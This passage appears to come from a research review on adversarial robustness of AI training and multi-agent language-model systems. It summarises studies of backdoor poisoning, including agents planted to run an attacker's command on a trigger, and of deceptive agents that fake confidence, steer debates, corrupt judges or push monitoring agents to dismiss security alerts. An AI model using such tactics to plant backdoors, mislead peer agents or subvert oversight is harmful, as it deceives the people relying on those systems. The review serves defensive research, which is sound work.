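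Poisoning worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough for any model. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' data and 0.00016% of the largest models'. If the attack had required a fixed fraction of the training data, poisoning the largest models would have taken more than 5,000 documents.

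As in federated learning, honest contributions dilute the backdoor but don't contradict it, because they don't contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. They also suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include poisoned text to learn the backdoor, since packing many poisoned examples into the same step made each one less effective.

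*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) uses a model with a single artificial neuron to offer a mathematical explanation of why diluting poisoned data helps so little. If the neuron can't learn new features, the required trigger strength grows as π^(−1/2) as the poisoned fraction π falls. If it can, it develops a detector for the trigger, and the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4). Cutting the poisoned fraction by a factor of 10,000 then requires a trigger 10 times as strong instead of 100 times, so dilution still helps somewhat in this model.

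The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples with little effect on the attack. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make a model secretly misuse its software tools. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and attacks commonly succeeded with about 1,000 or more.

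Clean data can even help the adversary. In *SilentCall*, the backdoor usually stayed hidden on ordinary prompts only if there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned examples that failed to plant a backdoor on their own but did so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The clean examples apparently train the model to associate the unusual behaviour with the trigger rather than with the task in general, so honest contributors may help the adversary by supplying them.

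### Harder behaviours and later training

Writing gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and Anthropic cautioned in its account of the study that the pattern might not hold for more harmful behaviours. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a harder behaviour. They wanted a computer-operating agent to run the adversary's command when it met a trigger, even after developers had given the poisoned model several stages of clean training.

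With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, or about half a million documents, the largest model, which had four billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path. With a rare string as the trigger, it did so on 10.5% of prompts. The success rate rose with model size in every configuration.

Hu and colleagues also tested the rare string with only 2,500 poisoned documents, and the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that were enough to produce gibberish. So a number of documents that is enough for one behaviour may have almost no effect for another. The experiment can't show whether this behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their fraction of the training data, because all the models read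 the same amount of text.

Later training on clean data has inconsistent effects on backdoors. In tests by Souly and colleagues, it slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time after an adversary poisoned 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Clean training on human preferences then deactivated it. The same kind of training left Hu and colleagues' backdoor almost unchanged.

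One person can write 250 documents, so a threshold counted in documents does not give the number of corrupted agents needed. Anthropic notes that an attacker's main obstacle is getting text into the training data at all, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer. A single corrupted agent may therefore be enough, however many honest people write the other documents.

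### What current projects check

Projects that accept computing power from strangers use different checks depending on what the strangers supply. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning of a 32-billion-parameter model, in which untrusted workers wrote the answers and trusted machines updated the model. Each worker also sent a compact record of the model's internal calculations. To check that the worker had used the right model, a trusted validator recomputed these calculations, which it could do up to 100 times faster than the worker had written the answer. Other checks tested for improbable word choices and answers that stopped too early.

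A fixed formula also assigned the questions, which prevents an adversary from choosing them. The arithmetic attack was so effective because the adversary had that choice. But a worker could perhaps still pass these checks by generating many answers with the right model and sending the one it preferred, as in the attack with long answers.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, with participation open to anyone with suitable hardware. Each participant trained a full copy of the model and sent compressed updates, so here the updates could be compared. A scoring system called Gauntlet, introduced with a smaller model in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), measured whether an update improved the model's predictions on a small sample of text. It gave a negative score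 to participants whose updates helped more on random text than on the text assigned to them, which discourages copying. It also scaled updates relative to their median size so that no participant could dominate by sending a very large one.

These checks would catch an update that damages the model, but a backdoored update can also improve the model, so it might pass. A participant could do its assigned work and add some poisoned documents. Each participant processed 5,760 passages per round, so 250 documents would be about 4% of its work in one round. It is an open question whether the backdoor would survive compression and averaging with other participants' updates.

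*Agora*, by Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), describes a model with 8.6 billion parameters, split into seven stages, that 330 contributor machines helped train. Contributors could hold only the middle stages, and the operator assigned each machine its stage, so an adversary couldn't easily gather its machines in one stage. An admission service checked that each machine ran unmodified software and gave it a signed credential that expired unless renewed. Other machines refused connections from any machine without a credential, and the operator could exclude a misbehaving participant by not renewing its credential.

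The operator's own machines averaged the copies of each stage, which kept contributors from tampering with the calculation. But much of the protection depends on the admission check, because the machines used a weighted mean. A contributor who got altered software past the check could in principle move a whole stage if nothing limited the values it sent.

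## Small teams of language model agents asked to agree

People also combine trained language models into teams that exchange written messages to agree on an answer. Each agent bases its next answer on its own interpretation of the messages, not on a fixed rule such as a mean or a median. Proofs about such rules therefore don't establish how many corrupted agents a team can withstand, and researchers have had to measure it.

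### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of agents play a simple game. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent sends all the others a number and a short justification, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it, a condition called correct-proposal validity. No agent has any reason to prefer one number to another.

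Even without corrupted agents, the groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Most failures were timeouts.

| Runs without corrupted agents | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, the smaller model | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, the larger model | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that corrupted agents may be present | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, not warned | 75.4% |

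The warning also roughly doubled the time the larger model took to agree. Both models are small, so stronger ones may do better.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four corrupted agents to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. A single corrupted agent made the success rate collapse, and in some settings every run timed out. Groups rarely stopped on an invalid result. The stopping rule helps explain this, because it requires a two-thirds majority, which is eight votes when three or four agents are corrupted. If the corrupted agents all vote to continue, one doubtful honest agent can keep the game going.

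The corrupted agents therefore stalled the group but hardly ever steered it. They were prompted to prevent agreement, not to steer it towards a number, and a timeout counted as a win. They also had to send everyone the same message, so they couldn't split the group by sending different messages to different agents, as happened in the voting group of ten. An adversary promoting a particular number might steer the group more often, because the honest agents had no preferences and were prompted to look at what most agents were proposing. If some honest agent had started with that number, the game would record the adversary's success as valid agreement.

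### Filtering the numbers first

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested a classical filter in a similar game with 15 honest agents, each running a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The filter removes the f lowest and f highest numbers from the previous round before an agent sees them. The agent can then write any number. The corrupted agents had instructions to push toward opposite ends of the range to keep the honest agents from converging.

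Without the filter, the honest agents agreed in 60% of runs with no corrupted agents, 30% with two and 20% with four. With the filter set to f = 6, they agreed in every run. Each figure comes from only ten runs, but the difference is large. With six corrupted agents and no filter, the honest agents never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

With 15 honest agents, the 3f + 1 condition allows at most seven corrupted ones, but the filter kept working with more. Anand and Pappas attribute this to a weak attack. Their corrupted agents proposed extreme numbers, which the filter is designed to remove, whereas numbers inside the honest range could get past it. The corrupted agents also had to send everyone the same number, so the one-third limit doesn't apply to them.

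Anand and Pappas also tried a densely linked network that meets the condition of Vaidya and colleagues for up to four corrupted agents. Agents without the filter already agreed most of the time on this network, and the filter added little.

Only part of the classical guarantee applies to language models. If f is set high enough, the remaining numbers still lie within the range of the honest agents' numbers. But the proof that honest agents converge requires them to average those numbers, and a language model may write something else. The experiment also couldn't have detected steering, because it counted a run as successful whenever the honest agents ended on the same number, wherever that number came from.

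A trained attacker can largely defeat such a filter. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to stop three honest agents from gathering at one position on a line. The attacker cut their rate of agreement from 46% to 14%, and a trimming filter raised it only to 23%. When the corrupted agent instead picked positions at random, the same filter raised the rate from 30% to 66%. The trained attacker had no effect in networks where it was linked to only one honest agent.

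### Arguing for a chosen wrong answer

Debates test steering more directly. The agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and arguments, revise for a few rounds and then vote. An adversary can pick a wrong answer beforehand and argue for it.

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) put one such adversary in each group of three agents. When all the agents ran GPT-3.5, agreement with the adversary rose by 28 to 40 percentage points over the debate, depending on the test, and the accuracy of the group's vote fell by 20 to 30 points. GPT-4o agents moved away from the adversary instead. Adding agents or rounds gave little protection. The adversary also voted, so in a group of three it could win by persuading one of the two honest agents.

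Ju and colleagues had three honest agents running Qwen3.5-9B debate difficult multiple-choice questions with one corrupted agent, which had no vote and had to argue for a randomly chosen wrong option. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 69% to 25%, and in at least 68.5% of debates, most of them ended up choosing the corrupted agent's option. The best attacker from earlier work reduced accuracy only to 43% on the same questions.

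How well a group resists a corrupted agent seems to depend on which models the honest agents run. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) studied groups of three in which a corrupted agent committed to a plausible wrong answer. They measured how often at least one honest agent ended with a wrong answer on problems that all the honest agents had solved at first.

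| Honest agents and test | No corrupted agent | One corrupted agent | One corrupted agent, and one honest agent replaced by a different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science problems | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

Nilayam and colleagues conclude that a mixture of models can act as a defence. But the replacement was always gpt-oss-120b, which may have helped because it was good at these problems rather than because it differed from the other models. The measure also counts a switch to any wrong answer, so it shows damage but not how often the adversary got the answer it wanted.

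### Can corrupted agents fake their confidence?

A group could give more weight to agents that are more likely to be right. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes weighting answers by confidence, in two steps. First, each agent switches to a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then adopts the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

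Zheng and colleagues report that this worked with six "malicious" agents out of seven, but those agents were ordinary, weaker models with no malicious aim, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini. Each task had ten questions, which the researchers chose to separate weak models from strong ones. In one mathematics test, the seven agents were right 70% of the time before they communicated, so most of the "malicious" answers must have been correct. The result shows that a good model can prevail over six honest but weaker ones, but it gives no threshold for corrupted agents.

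An agent that lies about its confidence can exploit both steps. Suppose six honest agents answer 12 with an average confidence of 0.9, and a corrupted agent answers 40 with a confidence of 1. The rule adopts 40, and would do so no matter how many honest agents answered 12, unless they also reported a confidence of 1.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this lie with one corrupted agent among seven. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the stronger honest agents were right 78% of the time before communicating in a complete network. Afterwards, no honest agent got any problem right, as one would expect if they had all copied the corrupted agent. The corrupted agent only repeated a weak model's poor answers, but an adversary could presumably have substituted any answer.

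A designer can try to measure agents' confidence instead of asking them to report it. Zheng and colleagues' other method estimates it from a model's internal activity, which requires access to the adversary's model. Ju and colleagues computed it from the probability an agent's model assigned to its stated answer, so that an agent couldn't just claim to be certain. When they hid the less confident agents' messages, accuracy under their attack rose only from 25% to 32%.

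*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) resolves conflicts between agents' entries in a shared memory by giving each type of content a fixed authority, ignoring the agents' self-reported confidence. An agent with a valid key can still gain influence by misstating the type of content it writes.

### Letting the recipient judge

In Lee and colleagues' alternative, each agent uses its own model to score its neighbours' answers and its own from 0 to 1. It then discards the lowest-scoring answers, up to F of them and only if they score below its own, and writes a new answer after reading the rest. A neighbour's claims about its own confidence have no effect. With seven agents and six rounds, the method takes 91 calls to a language model.

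In the AIME test, the honest agents' majority answer was correct for 77% to 83% of problems with the new method, depending on the network. Lee and colleagues then used a newer model, GPT-5.6-sol, for four honest agents facing three corrupted ones. Alone, the honest agents solved every problem from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. The majority answer of all seven agents was correct for 93% of the problems with the new method and 10% with weighting by claimed confidence.

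The method borrows its conditions from W-MSR. If the network is (F+1)-robust and no agent has more than F unreliable neighbours, Lee and colleagues prove two things:

- Every answer that an agent keeps has a score at least as high as the lowest score it gives to any reliable agent's answer.
- Discarding answers doesn't break the network into pieces that can no longer influence one another.

The experiments used a complete network, one with random links and one with few links, all of which met the robustness condition. Neither guarantee implies that the agents will reach the right answer. The first concerns scores, and a convincing wrong answer can score well. Written arguments also have no equivalent of the range of honest values, which limits the damage when agents exchange numbers.

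Ju and colleagues adapted three existing defences for use in debates with a persuasive attacker. With scoring by recipients, the honest agents' accuracy under attack was 37%. It rose to 46% with a version of the trimming filter that dropped the dissenting answer with the least support, still far below the 69% without an attack. They don't assume that the original theoretical guarantees apply to these versions.

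Training the honest agents worked much better. Ju and colleagues collected debates in which the adversary had put agents under pressure, and trained the agents to prefer the answers they would have given without that pressure. Accuracy under attack rose to 69%, and accuracy without an adversary didn't fall. But they didn't retrain the adversary against these agents, so a new attack might still succeed.

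### Corrupted judges

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) separate the agents that write answers from those that judge them. Each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria. For each answer, the system takes the geometric median of the evaluators' score vectors and adds up its entries. The answer with the highest total wins. The agent that wrote an answer can't raise its score, but an adversary that also controls evaluators can.

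Jo and Park tried this on one question with eight honest evaluators and a growing number of corrupted ones. The corrupted evaluators gave full marks to a corrupted author's answer and zero to all the others. The group still chose a correct answer with six corrupted evaluators, but with seven it chose the corrupted author's answer, even though honest evaluators were still the majority. As with gradients, bounded errors can still change the result.

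The choice of rule affected the result here. With the total scores that Jo and Park list for this question, an ordinary median would still have favoured two correct answers over the corrupted one, by 66 points to 39, even with seven corrupted evaluators. The geometric median is easier to pull toward seven identical vectors when the honest vectors are scattered.

The honest evaluators disagreed widely, giving one correct answer totals from 52 to 100. The corrupted answer was easy to recognise because it contained advertisements and altered numbers, and no honest evaluator gave it more than 39. Jo and Park warn that a corrupted answer could exploit this disagreement if honest evaluators rated it highly, so fewer than seven corrupted evaluators might then be enough.

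### One model writes the result

Some teams refine their answers in stages instead of voting. In a design called mixture of agents, a first row of models answers a question, a second row reads those answers and writes improved ones, and a final model uses the improved answers to write the result. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) studied a team with two rows of three models and a final model.

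The first test was a general one in which a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The final model, Llama-3.1-70B, won 38.1% of these comparisons working alone and 49.2% with an honest team. When one agent in the second row argued for misleading conclusions, the rate fell to 37.9%, so one deceptive agent among seven erased the team's entire benefit. The agent had no particular answer to promote, so this result measures lost quality.

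A second experiment did measure steering. The team answered multiple-choice questions about a long passage that the final model couldn't see. Honest agents had the right answer and argued for it, while deceptive agents argued against it and for a particular wrong answer.

| Deceptive agents in the first row | Deceptive agents in the second row | Final model chose their answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
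| 0 | 1 | 9% |
| 0 | 3 | 31% |
| 1 | 2 | 51% |
| 2 | 1 | 56% |
| 3 | 0 | 70% |
| 2 | 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 3 | 89% |

Three deceptive agents were more than twice as effective in the first row as in the second, even though the honest agents in the second row had the passage and knew the answer. Deceptive agents in the second row read honest arguments before writing their own, which made theirs less deceptive. When Wolf and colleagues hid those arguments from them, deceptive agents were more effective closer to the final model.

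One agent could do far more when each agent had only part of the passage. With a different final model, Mixtral-8x22B, one deceptive agent in the second row reduced accuracy from about 93% to 44%, and the final model chose that agent's answer half the time. The final model needed every agent's part of the passage and had no second source to check any part against.

Wolf and colleagues' best defence for this case sorts the second row's three answers into two groups by similarity and discards the smaller group. It raised accuracy to 82% and cut the deceptive agent's success rate from 50% to 8%. They tested it against only one deceptive agent. Two deceptive agents that gave similar answers could form the larger group, and the defence would then discard the honest answer.

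## Large populations of language model agents and committed minorities

When small teams of language model agents had to agree on a number, corrupted agents mostly stalled them. Larger populations may have no vote to stall. Their members interact in pairs, and many separate exchanges produce shared habits, called conventions, such as which of two words to use. An adversary can attack a convention with agents committed to a rival one. The critical mass is the smallest fraction of committed agents that overturns the old convention.

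### The naming game

Much of the work on critical mass starts from the naming game, in which agents try to settle on a name for something. Xie and colleagues studied a version with two names, A and B. Each agent keeps a list containing A, B or both, and every step works as follows:

1. A random agent, the speaker, picks a name from its list at random and says it to a random listener.
2. If the name is already on the listener's list, both agents delete everything else from their lists.
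3. If not, the listener adds the name to its list.

Committed agents always say A and never change their lists. All the others start with only B.

Suppose the population is very large and anyone can meet anyone. Let p be the committed fraction. Let a, b and u be the fractions of the population that are uncommitted and have only A, only B, or both names. Chance averages out in such a large group, and the fractions follow two equations:

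da/dt = −ab + u² + au + (3/2)pu

db/dt = −ab + u² + bu − pb

Without their last terms, the equations are symmetric in A and B. The term −ab comes from agents that hear the other name and become undecided. The terms containing u give the net number of undecided agents that settle on one name.

The last terms come from the committed agents, which turn B users into undecided agents at rate pb and undecided agents into A users at rate (3/2)pu. The factor is 3/2 because an undecided agent can convert in two ways. It may hear A from a committed agent, or it may speak to one and say A, which it does half the time.

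### Why the old convention gives way near 10%

To find where the population can come to rest, set both rates of change to zero. Let z = b + u, the share of agents that have B on their lists. The equations then give b = z² and

z[z³ − (2 − p/2)z + 1 + p/2] = 0

One solution is z = 0, where everyone has adopted A. It exists for every p, and a population that reaches it stays there. If p is small, the bracket is also zero at two values of z between 0 and 1. The larger one is a stable state in which most agents still use B. The smaller one is an unstable tipping point, and if z falls below it, the whole population ends up using A.

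| Committed agents | Agents with only B in the stable state | Agents with only B at the tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 38% |
| 5% | 89% | 45% |
| 9% | 74% | 57% |
| 9.79% | 65% | 65% |

As the committed fraction p rises, the stable B majority shrinks and the tipping point rises, until the two states merge at p = 0.0979. Above that value, B has no stable state and the whole population converts to A. The change is abrupt, since about two thirds of the agents still use only B just before the collapse.

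In a finite population, chance can carry the group past the tipping point even when p is below the threshold. Xie and colleagues found that the expected wait before the group switches grows exponentially with the number of agents when p is below the threshold, but only logarithmically when p is above it. A patient adversary may therefore overturn a small group's convention with fewer than 10% of the agents.

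### Other rules, other networks and people

The 10% figure applies to one set of rules. If only the listener shortens its list after a success, the threshold falls to about 7%, according to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015). *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) gives a range of 10% to 40% for versions in which individuals vary in commitment.

Sparse networks lower the threshold. Zhang, Lim and Szymanski (2012), in *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks*, replaced the two equations with nine that track pairs of neighbours. The threshold was about 8% when agents had ten neighbours on average and 5% when they had four. In sparse networks neighbours tend to hold the same name, so undecided agents appear only where a block of A users meets a block of B users. A committed agent also meets the same few neighbours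 repeatedly, which probably helps it convert them.

As in plurality votes, disagreement among the other agents helps a committed minority. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) found that the critical mass shrinks as the number of different opinions among the uncommitted agents grows. In extreme cases, the critical mass no longer depends on the size of the population. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) simulated agents that talked in groups and did not always accept a group's agreement. In one simulation, a single committed agent overturned the convention of a network of 327.

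Damon Centola and colleagues tested the idea on people in 2018. As *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes the experiment, 194 participants in ten groups played an online game in which they had to agree on a name for a face. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added computer-controlled players that pushed a different one and made up between 15% and 35% of the players. The results supported a threshold of 25%, but this figure is rough because there were only ten groups, each tested at a different share.

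### Conventions among language model agents

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), language models played a similar game. In each interaction, two agents simultaneously chose a letter, Q or M. Each gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its last few interactions in its prompt but was not told that it belonged to a population.

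Every population that started without any history settled on one letter. Agents with empty memories chose Q and M about equally often, but populations settled on M more often than Q. Of the 40 populations run with each model, all 40 settled on M with both Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, 36 with Llama 2 70B, and 26 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Flint Ashery and colleagues call M the strong convention and Q the weak one.

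They then filled every agent's memory with successes on one letter and added agents committed to the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the population.

| Model | Agents | Needed to overturn M (strong) | Needed to overturn Q (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
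| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The critical mass thus ranged from 2% to 67%, and the Llama 3.1 population abandoned Q without any committed agents.

The numbers vary because the models react differently to the same history. In the naming game, swapping the names A and B would change nothing, but Llama 3.1 agents don't treat names symmetrically. An agent that failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped throughout, it chose Q only 45% of the time, instead of the 85% that symmetry would require. Over many interactions, such differences move a population toward M. They also make M hard to replace, because agents that remember mostly successes with M seldom try anything else, while agents using Q keep experimenting.

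The percentages are rough, since one agent is more than 4% of a group of 24. For most of the models, Flint Ashery and colleagues also counted only conversions within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have converted the group later. Where one agent converted a group of 48, the threshold could be 2%, or a single agent could be enough in a group of any size.

### Ten thousand agents on a network

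Larger populations can help separate those two readings, but querying a language model for every move would be too expensive. An agent that remembers five interactions with two possible words can be in only 1,365 memory states, so Ariel Flint and colleagues recorded the probability that the model would choose each word in each state. A simulation can look up these probabilities instead of running the model, and its results closely match those of real agents.

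*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used these tables for the models Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. The agents chose between the two words in each of eleven pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "old" and "young". Populations had up to 100,000 agents, and the tests of critical mass used 10,000. The critical mass was the smallest committed fraction of agents that overturned the convention in half of 200 runs.

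In the most uneven network, every agent had at least four neighbours, the average was 8.64, and a few hubs had up to 100. In a more even network, the average was 4.76. An agent's position mattered far more in the uneven network.

| Position of the committed agents | Median critical mass, uneven network | Median critical mass, more even network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
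| Agents with the fewest neighbours | 34.9% | 15.4% |

In the uneven network, an adversary needs about a sixth of the places in interactions at the median, wherever it puts its agents. The simulation picks a random link for each interaction, so an agent's share of the interactions is proportional to its number of neighbours. The best-connected 2.5% of agents have about 55 neighbours each and fill about 16% of the places. The 35% with the fewest neighbours also fill about 16%, as do 16% of agents chosen at random. The adversary therefore needs the fewest agents if it uses hubs. A similar calculation for the more even network gives about 13% in all three cases.

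The critical mass varies widely around these medians from word to word. In several Llama conditions, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 overturned the weak convention, so the critical mass was at most 0.32%. In 27 conditions, it was at least 95%.

Passaro and colleagues also compared networks with randomly placed committed agents. The table gives the medians for a network in which each agent has four neighbours and one in which any two agents can meet.

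| Model | Convention under attack | Four neighbours each | Anyone can meet anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Strong | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | Weak | 5.1% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | Strong | 12.8% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | Weak | 10.2% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Strong | 42.2% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Weak | 7.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 30.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Weak | 0.3% | 0.2% |

As in the naming game, populations of GPT-4o and Phi-4 agents are easier to overturn on sparse networks. Populations of Llama agents are harder to overturn on sparse networks when the strong convention is under attack. A designer who tested one model in a well-mixed group could therefore overestimate or underestimate how robust a networked population would be.

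For two word pairs, changing the network changed which word won, even with no committed agents. GPT-4o populations of 10,000 always settled on "she" when any two agents could meet, but settled on "he" in 95% of runs when each agent had four neighbours. Someone who decides which agents talk to each other might be able to steer such a population without corrupting any of them.

### Group size and indirect tipping

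Results from small populations also may not hold in large ones. According to Passaro and colleagues, *Group Size Effects and Collective Misalignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Flint and colleagues, 2026) showed that the bias toward one convention changes with population size, and that this change differs between models. For two of the Llama word pairs, small groups reach agreement but large, well-mixed ones get stuck with both words in use. Passaro and colleagues found that Llama agents choosing between "more" and "less" took about 950 rounds to agree in a group of 100 and about 190,000 in a group of 200. When each agent had four neighbours, a group of 200 needed only 87 rounds.

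Most of these experiments offer only two options. Passaro and colleagues cite *Indirect Tipping*, another 2026 paper by Flint and colleagues, for the point that a larger set of conventions opens indirect routes from one to another and so changes how many agents an attack needs. Suppose replacing convention A with C takes 40% of the agents, while replacing A with B takes 10% and B with C takes 15%. An adversary whose agents can switch from promoting B to promoting C would then need only 15%, which a test of the direct route alone would not reveal.

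### Forecasting the effect of an attack

The studies of conventions measured the damage by carrying out the attack, whereas Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, tried to predict it from the behaviour of honest agents alone. They had groups of 12 agents, all using the small model Llama 3.1 8B, monitor a computer system. In each round, random pairs of agents decided whether to escalate the same security alert for human review or dismiss it. Each agent remembered its last five interactions.

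Under the prompt's rules, agents earned 100 points for matching their partner and lost 50 for differing. They were therefore following an instruction to conform, so the experiment can't show how much they would conform without one.

All 12 agents were honest for the first 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced k of them with committed agents that always dismissed the alert.

1. From the honest rounds, measure g(d), the average probability that an agent dismisses the alert when d of its last five partners did.
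2. Suppose that honest agents dismiss at some rate m during the attack. An honest agent has 11 possible partners, k of them committed, so each choice it remembers is a dismissal with probability φ = [k + (11 − k)m]/11.
3. Average g over the possible values of d to get the rate at which honest agents would respond:

F(m) = Σ C(5, d) φᵈ(1 − φ)⁵⁻ᵈ g(d), summed over d from 0 to 5

The forecast is the value of m for which F(m) = m, meaning that the honest agents' behaviour reproduces itself.

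In a scenario about a backup with one missing log entry, the probability g that an agent dismissed the alert was 0.208, 0.223, 0.266, 0.347, 0.490 and 0.661 as the number of remembered partners who had dismissed it rose from zero to five. Without committed agents, the equation balances when uncommitted agents dismiss the alert at a rate of m = 0.245. With six committed agents, it balances at about m = 0.48, where 76% of remembered choices are dismissals.

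Magistrali and Shani made their main forecasts for a similar scenario in which the missing entry had been found. They calculated the forecasts with a slightly simpler formula for φ, which counted an agent among its own partners, and finalized them before running the attacks.

| Committed agents among 12 | Forecast dismissal rate of honest agents | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
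| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The average error was about 0.6 percentage points. Magistrali and Shani used a looser standard for success, five points, which guessing 65% every time would have met with an average error of 2.9 points. They chose the type of model partly based on earlier attacks with one, three and six committed agents, although the forecasts used no data from those attacks.

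The method's forecast was less accurate in the scenario with the missing entry. After 30 rounds with six committed agents, honest agents dismissed the alert about 60% of the time, against a forecast of 48%. The committed agents in these tests gave a fixed, expert-sounding reason for every dismissal, but the formula counts only dismissals and leaves out any persuasion by argument.

### A shift without a tipping point

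Without committed agents, honest agents in the main scenario dismissed the alert about 53% of the time. Five committed agents, more than 40% of the group, raised this to 68%, well short of the complete conversions in the naming game.

Larger groups showed that the size of the shift depends on the corrupted fraction and hardly at all on the number of agents.

| Committed fraction | 12 agents | 24 agents | 48 agents |
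|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| One third | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.6% |
| One half | 68.8% | 68.1% | 67.4% |

The forecasts for the attacked groups in this table were all between 2.5 and 3.3 points too high.

The fitted equation has no tipping point. A population can have two stable states only if the slope of F exceeds 1 somewhere, meaning that a small rise in dismissals produces a larger one. Here the slope is at most 0.904, so each round of responses shrinks any difference between two starting rates. Committed agents raise the single stable rate, and it falls back when they are removed. However, the 95% interval for this bound runs from 0.783 to 1.021, and a value above 1 would allow a second stable state.

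Other populations may have a critical minority fraction. Magistrali and Shani cite *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), in which De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues fitted a response law for a whole population and used it to predict critical minority fractions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues also used the law to predict whether a population would recover or stay in its new state after the committed agents were gone.

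A small group's choices fluctuate even with one stable rate. Magistrali and Shani called a group captured when, for three rounds in a row, at least 75% of its honest agents had most recently chosen dismissal. In one test, all eight groups with six committed agents met this condition within 60 rounds, but so did one of eight groups with no committed agents. A single episode of capture is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

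An explicit rule gave much more protection. In another scenario, with the same reward for matching as before, the prompt stated that nobody may dismiss an alert when a required record is missing. Honest agents dismissed such alerts 1.1% of the time, and six committed agents with persuasive arguments raised this to 4.9%.

### What happens after the committed agents leave

Magistrali and Shani waited until groups with six committed agents were captured and then tried three remedies, with four groups for each:

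- **Replacing** the committed agents with new honest ones brought the dismissal rate back to 52.2%.
- **Converting** them into honest agents that kept a memory of the captured state brought it to 54.6%.
- **Removing** them and continuing with the other six brought it to 53.5%.

All three averages were within the forecast ranges, but removal was less reliable for individual groups. All four groups left the captured state within nine rounds, but all later returned to it for a time, and only one ended close to its original rate. Groups of six agents fluctuate more than groups of twelve, which may explain the relapses.

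The length of the attack made little difference to recovery. Eight groups attacked for five rounds returned to 52.9% after replacement, and eight attacked for thirty rounds returned to 53.1%. Agents remember only five interactions, so honest exchanges soon push everything the committed agents said out of memory. An agent with a longer memory might recover more slowly.

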